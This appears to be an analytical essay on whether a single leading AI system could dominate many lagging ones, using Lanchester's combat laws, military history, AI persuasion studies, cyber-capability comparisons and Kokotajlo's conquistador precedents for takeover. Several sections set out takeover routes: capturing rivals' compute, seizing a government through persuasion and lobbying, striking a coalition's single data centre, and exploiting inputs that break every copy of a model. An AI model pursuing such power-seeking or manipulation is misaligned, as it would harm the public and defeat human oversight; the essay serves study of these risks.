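On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. The company had found the results with unreleased Claude models, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. One paper describes an attack that surprised an independent reviewer who spoke to NPR. But NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) explains that the attack would need a quantum computer containing more atoms than the observable universe. Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* adds that the attack applies only to unused variants of two current methods, and that Anthropic found no faster attack for today's computers.

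The papers are therefore evidence of a lead in research, but not of power over existing systems. Nobody has reported whether older models could have found the same attack with more attempts. In July, Anthropic had used Claude to weaken two other encryption methods that nobody uses in practice, so some ability of this kind existed several months earlier.

A practical attack on a widely used method such as RSA would be a much clearer case of a threshold. Whoever had it could read traffic that everyone else would need trillions of years to decrypt by known methods, and adding more ordinary computers would not close that gap. Others could still protect themselves without discovering the attack. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's work recommend combining methods that rest on different mathematics and building systems in which each method is easy to replace. An attack on one method would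 then not be enough. But these defenses would have to be in place beforehand, because the leader could keep its discovery secret.

### Limits to planning

The case for diminishing returns is strongest for plans that stretch over years. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) argues that the world is too unpredictable for very elaborate long-term strategies to be worth much. Far enough into the future, even the best forecasting method does no better than a simple rule of thumb. A chess program can plan many moves ahead because the rules are fixed and the whole position is visible, which is rarely true in business or war.

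If small errors in a forecast double every three days, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by three days, and making it a thousand times smaller extends it by only about thirty. A leader whose data and models were that much better would forecast about a month further ahead than the lagging systems. That would matter in a short conflict, but much less in a competition that lasts ten years.

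Barak and Edelman also cite the cognitive test scores of Swedish men in different occupations. Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2. If processing information were the key to leadership, they argue, the top jobs would go to people about three standard deviations above average. This is fairly weak evidence about AI, since it covers only the narrow range of human ability, and companies choose executives for many other qualities. A reader of the essay objected more generally that an AI needs to find only one long-term plan that works, so their claim has to hold for every possible plan.

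Very simple computing elements can together carry out any computation if there are enough of them. Barak and Edelman think that people passed a similar point once they had language and printing, after which a civilisation was limited by its total resources rather than the intelligence of each member. They believe the main difference between Newton and Archimedes was that Newton could build on much more earlier work. If AI systems have passed the same point, many weaker systems together could in principle do anything the leader can. But the theory of computation guarantees only that simple elements can finish a computation eventually, and a huge grid of them running a chess program could be so slow that it loses every game on time.

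Barak and Edelman expect AI to become very good at hacking, engineering and scientific discovery, where people can judge each piece of work on its own merits. They don't claim that returns diminish in every field, and a leader would most likely look for a decisive advantage in these ones. Limits on planning would make it harder for the leader to foresee how its rivals will respond, but they wouldn't stop it from inventing something the rivals lack. The essay also predates the success of reinforcement learning in reasoning models, and when Barak and Edelman wrote it they had seen the method work mainly in games. Still, AI time horizons are measured in hours, far short of plans that last for years.

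### Factories, experiments, money and authority

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people have become far more powerful over the past few centuries, with much the same brains, because they accumulated tools, knowledge and institutions. A more intelligent system does not automatically control any of these.

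Drug development shows how this could favour the many. Suppose the leader controls a tenth of the world's capacity for clinical trials and the others control the rest, as they do with compute in the running example. If 30 percent of the leader's candidate drugs work and 10 percent of everyone else's do, then every hundred trials worldwide yield three new drugs for the leader and nine for the others. The leader would need a 90 percent success rate to match them. If the others' rate were 12 percent, the leader could not match them even if every one of its candidates worked. A better system can still win by inventing something of a different kind, such as a way to avoid most trials, but then it has crossed a threshold.

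Law and money set similar limits. A company cannot approve its own drugs, command an army or seize a rival's land, however good its AI is. It can earn money and buy factories, but suppliers need time to build them, and governments can refuse permission. A leader that can act only once also has to be nearly certain of success. A nuclear first strike that destroyed 95 percent of an enemy's hundred warheads would still leave five. In an interview with Rodriguez about nuclear deterrence, two guests argued that a country cannot test a first strike on the real target, so even a large lead in AI would leave it unsure of the result.

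### Whether a modest lead can be decisive

Years before the exchange with Davidson over a six-month lag, Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a modest lead could overcome such limits. Kokotajlo reasons that for much of history, a thirty-year lead in technology was probably not enough to dominate everyone else, but during and after the Industrial Revolution it probably was. Faster progress seems to shorten the lead needed. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the industrial era, a lead of three years, or even about four months, could be enough. Companies often have leads of that length.

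A lead in technology also depends on the economy around it. If the German army of 1939 had been moved back to 1910, it would have lacked much of the trade and infrastructure that kept it supplied. A company with advanced designs would have a similar problem if nobody else could make the parts.

Kokotajlo later found a different flaw himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in time with a lead measured in ideas. Suppose a company has 300 secret ideas and is three years ahead of its rivals, who gain 100 ideas a year. If everyone gains ideas ten times as fast, the same 300 ideas put it only about four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 secret ideas.

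Whether the leader could pull away depends on where the ideas come from. If every company makes all its own discoveries and keeps them secret, the leader's lead in time stays the same and its lead in ideas grows, as in Cotra's argument about a lag of a few months. If the leader makes only a tenth of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, the others speed up almost as much as it does, and its lead in time shrinks. A coalition that shared its discoveries widely would give the leader some of the benefit but make pulling away much harder.

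Kokotajlo still thinks that faster progress reduces the lead needed for dominance, and that leads of the necessary length are fairly common. He guesses that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a period of faster progress could probably gain a decisive advantage. He imagines the company taking control of a government through lobbying and political campaigns, rather than fighting one. This would give it the legal authority and physical resources it lacked. A better AI's success at this would depend largely on how well it can persuade people.

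### Whether rival persuaders cancel a better one

Recent experiments suggest that AI can persuade people better than human experts can, although Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with persuasion and gave the example of trying to talk a dog out of a bone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain discussed a political question in writing with either a person or an AI system. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved them, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

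| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. This restriction cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and that number predicted the shift in opinion very well. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

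A stronger model may be only slightly more persuasive than a weaker one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Hackenburg and others that factual content affects persuasion more than model size does. This would help lagging systems, since last year's models can also write long replies quickly. Longer replies are not always more persuasive, though. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, cutting the AI's replies by about half did not detectably weaken their effect, but removing facts and arguments did.

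None of these experiments had two AI systems argue opposite sides with the same person, so whether rival persuaders cancel out remains untested. Suppose they do, and a conversation with the leader's system moves people 14 points while one with a lagging system moves them 10 points the other way. If everyone talks to both, the leader gains 4 points on average, which would decide many elections. But if the leader reaches 5 percent of voters and the lagging systems together hold 13.5 times as many conversations, each with a different person, they reach 67.5 percent. The leader then moves average opinion 0.7 points, and the lagging systems move it 6.75 points in the opposite direction. The result depends on whether the lagging systems can reach new people or only compete for the same ones.

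The effects also fade, which makes repeated contact more important. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people a message reaches tends to vary much more than its persuasiveness, so reach can matter more for public opinion. They also warn that companies could bias a debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for. The many could avoid this by running open-weight models themselves.

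Having many systems helps much less when only a few people's decisions matter. A minister or a company's board has limited time to listen, and the leading system might need to convince them only once. In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. But giving a small sum to charity is very different from giving up power, so this experiment does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

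### What decides each activity

The table sorts activities by what probably matters most when the leader is about a year ahead. Several entries are judgements, because nobody has compared one leading system with many older ones.

| Activity | Deciding factor | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems within reach of older models, with a reliable check | Numbers | One success is enough |
| Solving open problems beyond every older model | Quality | More attempts do not help if the chance is zero |
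| Learning a new situation from few trials | Quality | Extra copies do not provide extra experience |
| Breaking a widely used encryption method | Quality | One discovery can defeat any amount of ordinary computing |
| Influencing public opinion | Numbers | Reach matters more than a small difference in persuasiveness |
| Persuading a few powerful people | Quality, if anything | They have little time to listen, and one success may be enough |
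| Planning over many years | Physical resources | Forecasts soon become unreliable for both sides |
| Developing and manufacturing drugs | Physical resources | Trials and factories limit output |
| Approving products or commanding armies | Physical resources and legal authority | Intelligence alone gives no right or means to act |

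## Numbers against quality in war

Armies and navies have often had to choose between a few excellent weapons and many ordinary ones, so war offers a long record of contests like the one between the leader and the many. A mathematical theory also describes how many weaker units it takes to beat a stronger one. In the running example, it implies that the leader needs agents 182 times as effective as the others if the many can all fight at once, but only 13.5 times as effective if they have to fight one at a time. However, the theory has fitted real battles badly, and how commanders used their forces often mattered more than numbers or weapons.

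### Lanchester's two laws

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out the theory around the start of the First World War. Let L be the number of units the leader has and M the number the many have. Each of the leader's units destroys u enemy units per hour, and each unit of the many destroys v. If every unit can fire at any enemy, a side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

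dL/dt = −vM and dM/dt = −uL.

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves uL dL = vM dM. Adding up these small changes over the whole battle gives

uL² − vM² = constant.

If uL² is larger than vM² at the start, it stays larger, so the many run out of units first. A side's strength is therefore the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. Analysts call this the square law. Numbers matter this much because doubling a force doubles the damage it does and halves the enemy fire on each of its members.

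In a narrow mountain pass, only the soldiers at the front can fight, and the rest wait their turn. A series of such duels costs the two sides losses in a fixed ratio, whatever their numbers:

dL/dM = v/u, so uL − vM = constant.

A force's strength is then its quality multiplied by its number, which is the linear law. The same law applies when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger force also presents more targets.

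The table shows how much more effective the leader's units must be for an even fight. The ratios are based on different assumptions about how much compute is usable and how much each attempt requires.

| Units of the many for each of the leader's | Quality needed, square law | Quality needed, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 7.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 4.5 | 20 times | 4.5 times |
| 13.5 | 182 times | 13.5 times |
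| 27 | 729 times | 27 times |

The winner can depend on which law applies. If 1,000 leading agents, each 100 times as effective as a lagging one, fight 13,500 lagging agents under the square law, the lagging agents win with about 9,070 left. Under the linear law, the leading agents win with 865 left.

Nobody knows how effective a leading agent would be in a fight against lagging ones, but the success rates calculated earlier give a rough idea. If the failure rate is constant, the leader is 128 times as likely as a system a year behind to succeed at a task as long as the leader's horizon. That would be enough to win under the linear law but not under the square law. On METR's logistic curve, the leader is only 3.5 times as likely to succeed at such a task, and it would lose under both laws.

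In *Geek of the week*, an article on Lanchester for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Davies concludes that a larger air force doesn't need weapons as good as its opponent's, because its numbers make up the difference once it is close enough in quality. This is the lagging systems' best hope under the square law, and it means that how far behind they are matters more than small changes in their number.

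### Whether all the many can fight at once

A thousand separate organisations benefit from the square law only if they can all join the same fight. Commanders with smaller armies have long tried to prevent this. They manoeuvre to be stronger than the enemy at one place, even though they are weaker overall (Alman and Venable, 2020, *Bending the Principle of Mass*).

The square law shows how much this can achieve. If the leader fights the many in m equal groups, one after another, each group costs it an amount of strength proportional to the square of that group's size. The total cost is

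m × (13.5/m)² = 182/m.

If the many fight in two groups, the leader needs agents 91 times as effective as theirs. With ten groups it needs 18 times, and with a thousand it needs only 0.18 times, so it could win even with less effective agents. The linear law favours the leader less, because under it the leader's own units also have to wait their turn to fight.

In some contests, all the lagging AI systems could act against the leader at once. A thousand companies can sell competing products at the same time, and their systems can all argue against the leader's in public. But the companies' computer networks are separate, and an attacker can choose which one to enter first. The others can send warnings and repairs, but they may have no way to strike back. The lagging systems would fight together only if they noticed the attack and responded before the leader had finished with its first victim,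 which would be difficult if the leader's agents worked much faster.

Lanchester's equations describe contests in which each side can reduce the other's ability to continue, so neither law applies if the lagging systems only need to match the leader's results. A lagging system that looks for a new drug does not destroy any of the leader's agents, and its chances of finding one depend on repeated attempts and division of labour.

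### Tests on real battles

Testing the laws requires daily figures for both sides' strength and losses, and few battles left such records. *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations to the Battle* (2004) cites this shortage as the reason researchers have not agreed on whether any such law exists. Most recent tests use two Second World War battles, the Soviet-German tank battle at Kursk in 1943 and the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45.

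When the researchers counted only the forces fighting each day at Kursk, the linear law fit best among the simple forms. It accounted for 62 percent of the variation in losses, compared with 29 percent for the square law and 54 percent for a third form, in which a side's losses depend on its own size and not on the enemy's.

The linear law's slight advantage disappears when researchers count the forces differently. In *Fitting Lanchester equations to the battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) combined soldiers, armoured carriers, tanks and artillery into one weighted measure of strength. They searched for the best parameter values and found that many different versions of the equations fitted about equally well. For the Ardennes, even good versions explained only about 30 percent of the variation. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) covered the whole campaign,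 included aircraft flights, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

The Dupuy Institute, a research group that collects data on historical battles, says the Lanchester equations failed tests on these two databases. One reason may be that other weapons besides tanks destroy tanks, so *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019) uses equations that include tank losses to artillery. Another difficulty is that an army's size changes slowly during a battle, while its losses rise and fall with its orders, the ground and the weather. Even if the equations fit well, two battles would be very little evidence for a general law.

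In the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, Horwood, MacKay and Price examined several air campaigns and found that combat did not follow the square law, even though air combat might seem a better match for it because aircraft can often choose their targets. They found instead a consistent difference between attacking and defending. A single number for each side's quality leaves this out, because the same aircraft may be more effective in one role than in the other.

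The figure of 182 is therefore a poor forecast for a real fight, because it assumes an idealised one. Evidence from Kursk and the air campaigns suggests that extra numbers usually help less than the square law implies. If so, the leader would need a smaller, though still considerable, advantage in quality.

### How commanders use their forces

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that how armies use their forces explains the outcome of battles better than their numbers or technology do. Since the First World War, he wrote, successful armies have relied on a set of methods he called the modern system. Attackers use cover, move in small groups and suppress the enemy with supporting fire. Defenders spread out in depth and hold troops in reserve. These methods greatly reduce an army's exposure to modern weapons, and an army that has not mastered them can lose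 very quickly.

Two of Biddle's cases show how little weapons or numbers alone can decide. In March 1918, German troops broke through the British lines in France with much the same kinds of weapons that had failed to break the deadlock for three years. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, British forces attacked near Caen with more than a thousand tanks after very heavy bombing, but gained only a few miles against German defences arranged in depth.

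The Battle of 73 Easting, fought in the Iraqi desert on 26 February 1991, seems at first to be purely a victory for quality. By the usual account, an American unit called Eagle Troop, with nine M1A1 tanks and a dozen lighter armoured vehicles, destroyed 28 Iraqi tanks, 16 personnel carriers and 30 trucks in 23 minutes and lost none of its own. Counting only tanks, under the square law an American tank would have to be at least 9.7 times as effective as an Iraqi one for an even fight. A victory without losses implies a much larger advantage.

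The Americans had better guns and thermal sights that worked through blowing sand. But Biddle pointed out that the Iraqis also made serious mistakes. They gave themselves too little warning of the attack, and many of their tanks stood behind loose piles of sand that revealed their positions but could not stop a shell. He concluded from computer simulations of the battle that the Americans would have suffered far heavier losses against a more skilful opponent, even with the same technology.

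The equivalent for AI would be the software and organisation around a model, such as the memory handling that raised Astra's score so much on ARC-AGI-3. If the lagging companies can make gains of that size and the leader neglects to, a weaker model could do better than its lag suggests. But organisation might just as easily favour the leader, since one company can decide how to deploy its agents much faster than a thousand can.

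### Why a large sum of poor resources may be weak

In *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley (2018) examines whole countries rather than battles. He objects to measuring power by gross figures such as population and total output, because they leave out a country's costs. A large, poor population produces a lot but consumes most of it. Its government needs more of the rest to keep order and run inefficient industries, which leaves little for a contest with another country.

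Ideally, one would subtract these costs from a country's resources, but historical data on them are scarce. Beckley instead multiplied total output by output per head. Across wars and disputes since the early nineteenth century, this product predicted the winner more often than total output alone.

His main cases are long rivalries in which one side looked much stronger by gross measures than it turned out to be. China lost to Britain in the Opium Wars and to Japan in 1894–95, although it had by far the largest population of the three. In the First World War, Germany defeated Russia, which had more than twice as many people. The Soviet Union scored well on measures that counted soldiers and steel but could not keep up with the United States.

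A calculation for Britain and China in 1870, using the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates in 1990 dollars, shows what the multiplication does.

| | Total output | Output per head | Product, with Britain at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $190 billion | $530 | 31 |
| Britain | $100 billion | $3,190 | 100 |

China produced almost twice as much as Britain, but Britain comes out about three times as strong.

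Beckley's measure is N × y², where N is population and y is output per head. Lanchester's square law instead squares the number. A country outnumbered 13.5 to 1 equals its rival on Beckley's measure if each of its people produces √13.5, or 3.7, times as much. Under Lanchester's law, its quality would have to be 13.5², or 182, times as high. This large difference is a reason not to apply either formula directly to AI. Beckley chose his as a rough substitute for missing data, and there is no theoretical reason why the exponent on output per head must be exactly two.

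Both his measures also fail in some cases. The United States was far ahead of North Vietnam in total output and in output per head, and it still did not win. A weaker country can hold out if it cares more about the result or can inflict more losses than its opponent will accept, and holding out might be enough for the many lagging AI systems.

Beckley's subtraction of costs applies to AI more safely than his formula does. In the running example, the 2.7-fold compute advantage of the many lagging systems already excludes the machines they cannot free, which is the largest cost Beckley would look for. If messages between a thousand organisations used up a third of the remaining compute, the advantage would shrink to 1.8. On the other hand, a rented data centre full of last year's models can suspend its ordinary work in an emergency, while a country must keep feeding its people.

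### Production in the Second World War

The Second World War is the clearest case of a coalition winning largely through production. In 1944, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain built about 163,000 aircraft, while Germany and Japan built about 68,000, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. Under the square law, German and Japanese aircraft would have had to be 5.8 times as effective to make up for this, even if both sides had lost aircraft and trained pilots at the same rate. Germany had excellent tanks, but it built only about 1,350 of the heavy Tiger I, while the United States built about 49,000 Shermans.

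The Allies needed time to turn this advantage into victory. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, although the French and British had about as many tanks as the Germans and some French tanks had thicker armour and bigger guns. The English Channel and the depth of Soviet territory then kept Britain and the Soviet Union in the war long enough for the Allies' industrial output to decide it. In the example, the lagging systems would need similar protection, such as backups, spare data centres or networks that the leader cannot reach, to survive a first attack and benefit from their greater resources.

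The coalition also included the United States, which had a more productive economy than Germany and could supply its allies with trucks, food and aircraft. The war is therefore better evidence that an alliance can win when it includes one of the strongest powers than that many weak powers can win on their own.

### What the Dreadnought made obsolete

A new weapon can lead military planners to treat older ones as nearly worthless long before it defeats them in battle. HMS Dreadnought, which Britain completed in December 1906, had ten 12-inch guns, while most earlier battleships had four heavy guns. Its turbines drove it at 21 knots, about three knots faster than most older battleships. Navies soon divided battleships into dreadnoughts and pre-dreadnoughts and stopped ordering the older kind.

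Dreadnought was far too weak to fight a whole fleet. Eight of its ten heavy guns could fire to one side, twice as many as on a typical older battleship. If the ships had otherwise been equal, the square law would have made one Dreadnought worth only √2, or 1.4, older ships. This calculation leaves out its speed and long-range accuracy, which would have let it keep its distance and choose when to fight. But thirteen older battleships that managed to surround it would very probably have sunk it.

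Its lead was also short, since Germany began building its own dreadnoughts in 1907 and had the first in service in 1909. Britain's older battleships, the largest such fleet in the world, lost much of their value too, so Britain gave up part of its advantage in numbers to gain one in quality. It kept its naval superiority because it could build more of the new ships than Germany. An AI leader that was similarly ahead in production would be in a much stronger position than one with a better model but few chips.

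If a year's progress in AI is like the step to the Dreadnought, last year's systems still have some value in large numbers, and their owners should copy the new design as fast as they can. The analogy works less well if the leader's new capability has no older equivalent. A battleship from 1900 could still hit a Dreadnought, but if a model has no chance of finding a certain flaw, using thirteen such models doesn't help.

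### Cheap drones

Cheap drones have recently shifted the balance in war towards quantity. According to The Week's *A killer robot revolution*, Ukraine has used them to hold Russia's larger army to a deadlock. Some cost only a few hundred dollars, and drones cause up to 90 percent of Russia's tens of thousands of monthly casualties. Ukrainian sea drones the size of a jet ski have sunk or damaged at least 19 warships and made Russia's Black Sea fleet largely ineffective.

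Iran achieved something similar against the United States in the war of 2026. In *خسارة حرب المستقبل*, an essay on the future of American military power, former Pentagon official Paul Scharre (2026) writes that American forces controlled the air and carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days. Even so, Iran fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. It destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and it still controlled the Strait of Hormuz when he wrote the essay. Scharre judges that the United States did not achieve its aims, although it was much stronger than Iran by every measure.

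Cost partly explains this. According to The Week, an Iranian Shahed-136 drone costs about $35,000 and an American interceptor missile costs $4 million to $12 million, 114 to 343 times as much. Defenders shot down most of the drones but used up a large part of their interceptors. If all 4,400 drones had been Shaheds at that price, they would have cost $154 million in total, about half the cost of a single American E-3 radar aircraft that Iranian missiles destroyed (about $300 million).

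Iran stopped the stronger side from winning, but it did not match American results or outproduce the United States, and it suffered far more damage than it inflicted. Geography also helped Iran, since a few weapons near a narrow strait can stop a great deal of shipping. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), the defence analyst John Arquilla treats the war as another failure of strategic air power, this time assisted by AI. One campaign cannot show whether better AI would have changed the result, because bombing may be a poor way to achieve aims like these.

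Cheap drones are not necessarily outdated, either. Ukraine's hundreds of manufacturers keep changing their designs, and both sides look for ways to defeat the other's latest model. Russia developed drones controlled through a thin optical cable, which radio jamming cannot stop. Where jamming is strong, a thousand older, radio-controlled drones may be as useless as one. Drones support the case for numbers only while each one has a reasonable chance of getting through.

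Jensen (2026) argues in *The Art of Swarming* that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather large forces in one place. He thinks drone swarms could help attackers again, but only if commanders have a clear idea of how to use them. Biddle made a similar argument about earlier weapons.

### RAND's study of AI and military power

In January 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study by Zachary Burdette and six colleagues on how AI might change the balance between quantity and quality. They expected quantity to gain a significant edge as robotic weapons become cheaper and more capable, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They also expected the best and most expensive weapons to keep important roles.

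The researchers' historical example is the Messerschmitt Me 262, a German jet fighter of the Second World War. According to ScienceBlog's account of the study, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, the jet was about nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs would have matched the jets, since 3² = 9. The researchers considered a ninefold advantage about the largest any side could expect against a sophisticated opponent.

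A future version of the example has 300 advanced robotic fighters, again nine times as lethal, facing 950 simpler drones. The strength of the drones relative to the fighters is

(950/300)² / 9 = 1.11,

so the drones win narrowly. If they had to fight one at a time, their relative strength would be only 950 / (300 × 9) = 0.35, and they would lose badly. ScienceBlog writes that the cheaper swarm wins "every time", but this is true only under the square law, which Horwood and colleagues found that air combat does not follow.

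The cost of the aircraft matters as much as their number. RAND estimated that a country could buy 4.7 robotic fighters similar to the experimental American XQ-58 for the price of one Chinese J-20 with a pilot. Under the square law, an equal budget spent on robotic fighters would win unless each J-20 was more than 22 times as effective as one of them, while under the linear law the threshold would be 4.7 times. In the past, the side with more and cheaper aircraft often had to spend more in total because each one needed a trained pilot, a cost that autonomous aircraft remove.

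Hiding is another advantage for the weaker side, according to the study. Armies could use AI to coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed for gaps between satellite passes. Combining data from many sensors into one reliable picture is a mathematically hard problem, and better reasoning cannot supply information that no sensor has collected. The hardness result is about the worst cases, so it doesn't guarantee that a clever hider will succeed, but missing information limits any system. The more numerous side could make thousands of false targets for each real one.

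RAND compares only good weapons with cheap ones, but the leader in AI could also buy cheap drones and put its best AI in them. The lagging countries have an advantage only if they can produce more drones than the leader or if last year's AI is good enough to fly them. Homeland Security Newswire reports that RAND advised the United States not to assume that being first with AI would give it an unassailable lead, and to plan for opponents that adapt.

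### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The Spanish conquests in America are much older evidence for quality over numbers. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and two years later he controlled the capital of an empire of several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Kokotajlo (2020) uses these cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* to argue that a small group with somewhat better technology and strategy can sometimes conquer a much larger one.

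Kokotajlo thinks technology alone cannot explain the conquests. The Spaniards' armour, horses and guns were new to their opponents, but they had few guns, and armoured men could still be killed. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment would have taken Mexico. He thinks the conquerors were also better at diplomacy and at judging which risks they could take, because the Spanish and Portuguese had practised conquest elsewhere. He argues that an AI with a comparable advantage in cunning might not need astonishing weapons to achieve similar success.

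The strongest objection is that the Spaniards had many local allies. By the final attack on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies who resented Aztec rule. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. The two armies were therefore roughly similar in size, and more than 98 percent of the attackers were not Spanish. Under the square law, if the 1,000 Spaniards had faced 80,000 warriors without allies, each Spaniard would have had to be 6,400 times as effective as an Aztec warrior to match them.

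Disease and civil war also helped the conquistadors greatly. Smallpox killed many people in Mexico during the campaign, and Pizarro reached the Incas during an epidemic and just after a war over who should be emperor. After readers pressed him on disease, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might require a time of chaos. He later withdrew that suggestion after reading three long history books. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk on the same cases, he says his overall view had not changed.

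His third case partly answers the objection. Afonso de Albuquerque helped Portugal seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents had guns, sometimes more than he did, and neither plague nor civil war helped him. But he wanted only the ports, so he never had to defeat whole empires on land, and his ships let him choose where to attack. He also relied on local allies.

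These conquests are good evidence that a small, capable group can divide a larger one and use part of it against the rest, but they are weak evidence about the question here because it assumes that the many stay united. If the Tlaxcalans and other peoples had joined the Aztecs, Cortés would almost certainly have lost. Pizarro's method of seizing one person or place on which everything else depends could still work against a united group. A coalition that gave all its orders through a single data centre would be vulnerable to such an attack, however many members it had.

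### How software differs from soldiers

An army needs months to train a replacement for a lost soldier, but if an opponent disables an AI agent, its owner can restart it from the same weights, as long as the weights file and a computer to run it on survive. This undermines the reasoning behind the square law, in which an early loss leaves a side with fewer units to fight back and so leads to further losses.

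If both sides restart their agents immediately, L and M in Lanchester's equations stay constant. The leader then does damage at a rate of uL and the many at a rate of vM. Each side's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square, so the leader inflicts more damage than it suffers once its agents are more than 13.5 times as effective as the many's. Fast restarts remove the many's greatest advantage under the square law, but they also make it very hard for the leader to eliminate the many.

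An AI model can also be copied in a way that a skilled soldier cannot, so a company can run its best model on every chip it owns. Operators of lagging systems can replace thousands of old copies with a new open-weight model in days, whereas a Dreadnought took over a year to build. If someone published or stole the leader's weights, anyone with those weights and suitable machines could match its model almost at once.

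Identical copies of a model share the same weaknesses. If the leader finds an input that makes one copy of an open-weight model fail, the same input will probably work against every other copy. In war, soldiers with different training would rarely all fall for the same trick. A coalition that runs models from several developers would lose less to any one harmful input, although even these models share many mistakes.

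The permanent losses in a conflict between AI systems would be computers, electricity, money and access. Capturing a computer hurts the defender more than destroying it, because the attacker can then run its own agents on it. In the running example, the many can use 27 percent of world compute. If the leader captured 8.5 percentage points of that, less than a third, each side would have 18.5 percent, and the many's advantage in attempts would fall from 13.5 to 5.

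## Attack and defence of computer systems

An AI system must break into the other side's computers before it can capture them. Attackers usually get in through a flaw, a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, and they write a program called an exploit to use it. Defenders look for the same flaws to fix them first. Researchers have compared lagging and leading AI systems at both tasks. In July 2026, a company used a lagging open-weight model after agents from a leading laboratory had attacked the company.

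### The lag in cyber tasks

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026) compares open-weight models with earlier closed ones in two tests. One has 70 separate tasks, ranging from problems for a technically trained beginner to those for an expert with ten years' experience. The other is a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through.

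| | Separate tasks | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty | 32 steps across about 20 machines |
| Budget for each model | 5 attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens each | 10 runs, up to 100 million tokens each |
| GLM-5.2 matches | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro matches | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Less than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

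From these results, AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The range fits only the better of the two open models, because DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the network. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such networks. Unlike well-protected real networks, they also have no defenders who respond to attacks. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until about the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing during a long task. A fresh copy could continue from there if the model had lost track, but not if it lacked the skill, because every copy would lack it too.

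The running example assumes that an attempt costs the many a fifth of what it costs the leader, but actual price gaps vary widely. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, a factor of 2.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, a factor of 45. Replacing the example's factor of 5 with these would change the compute ratio from 13.5 to about 7 or about 120. The factors come from list prices and from closed models that were no longer the best, so they mainly show how uncertain the ratio is.

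AISI compared the open models with closed ones from February 2026 or earlier, so its comparison leaves out Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April made some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of building exploits, into one index, and places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, led the open-weight models on this index and scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months before.

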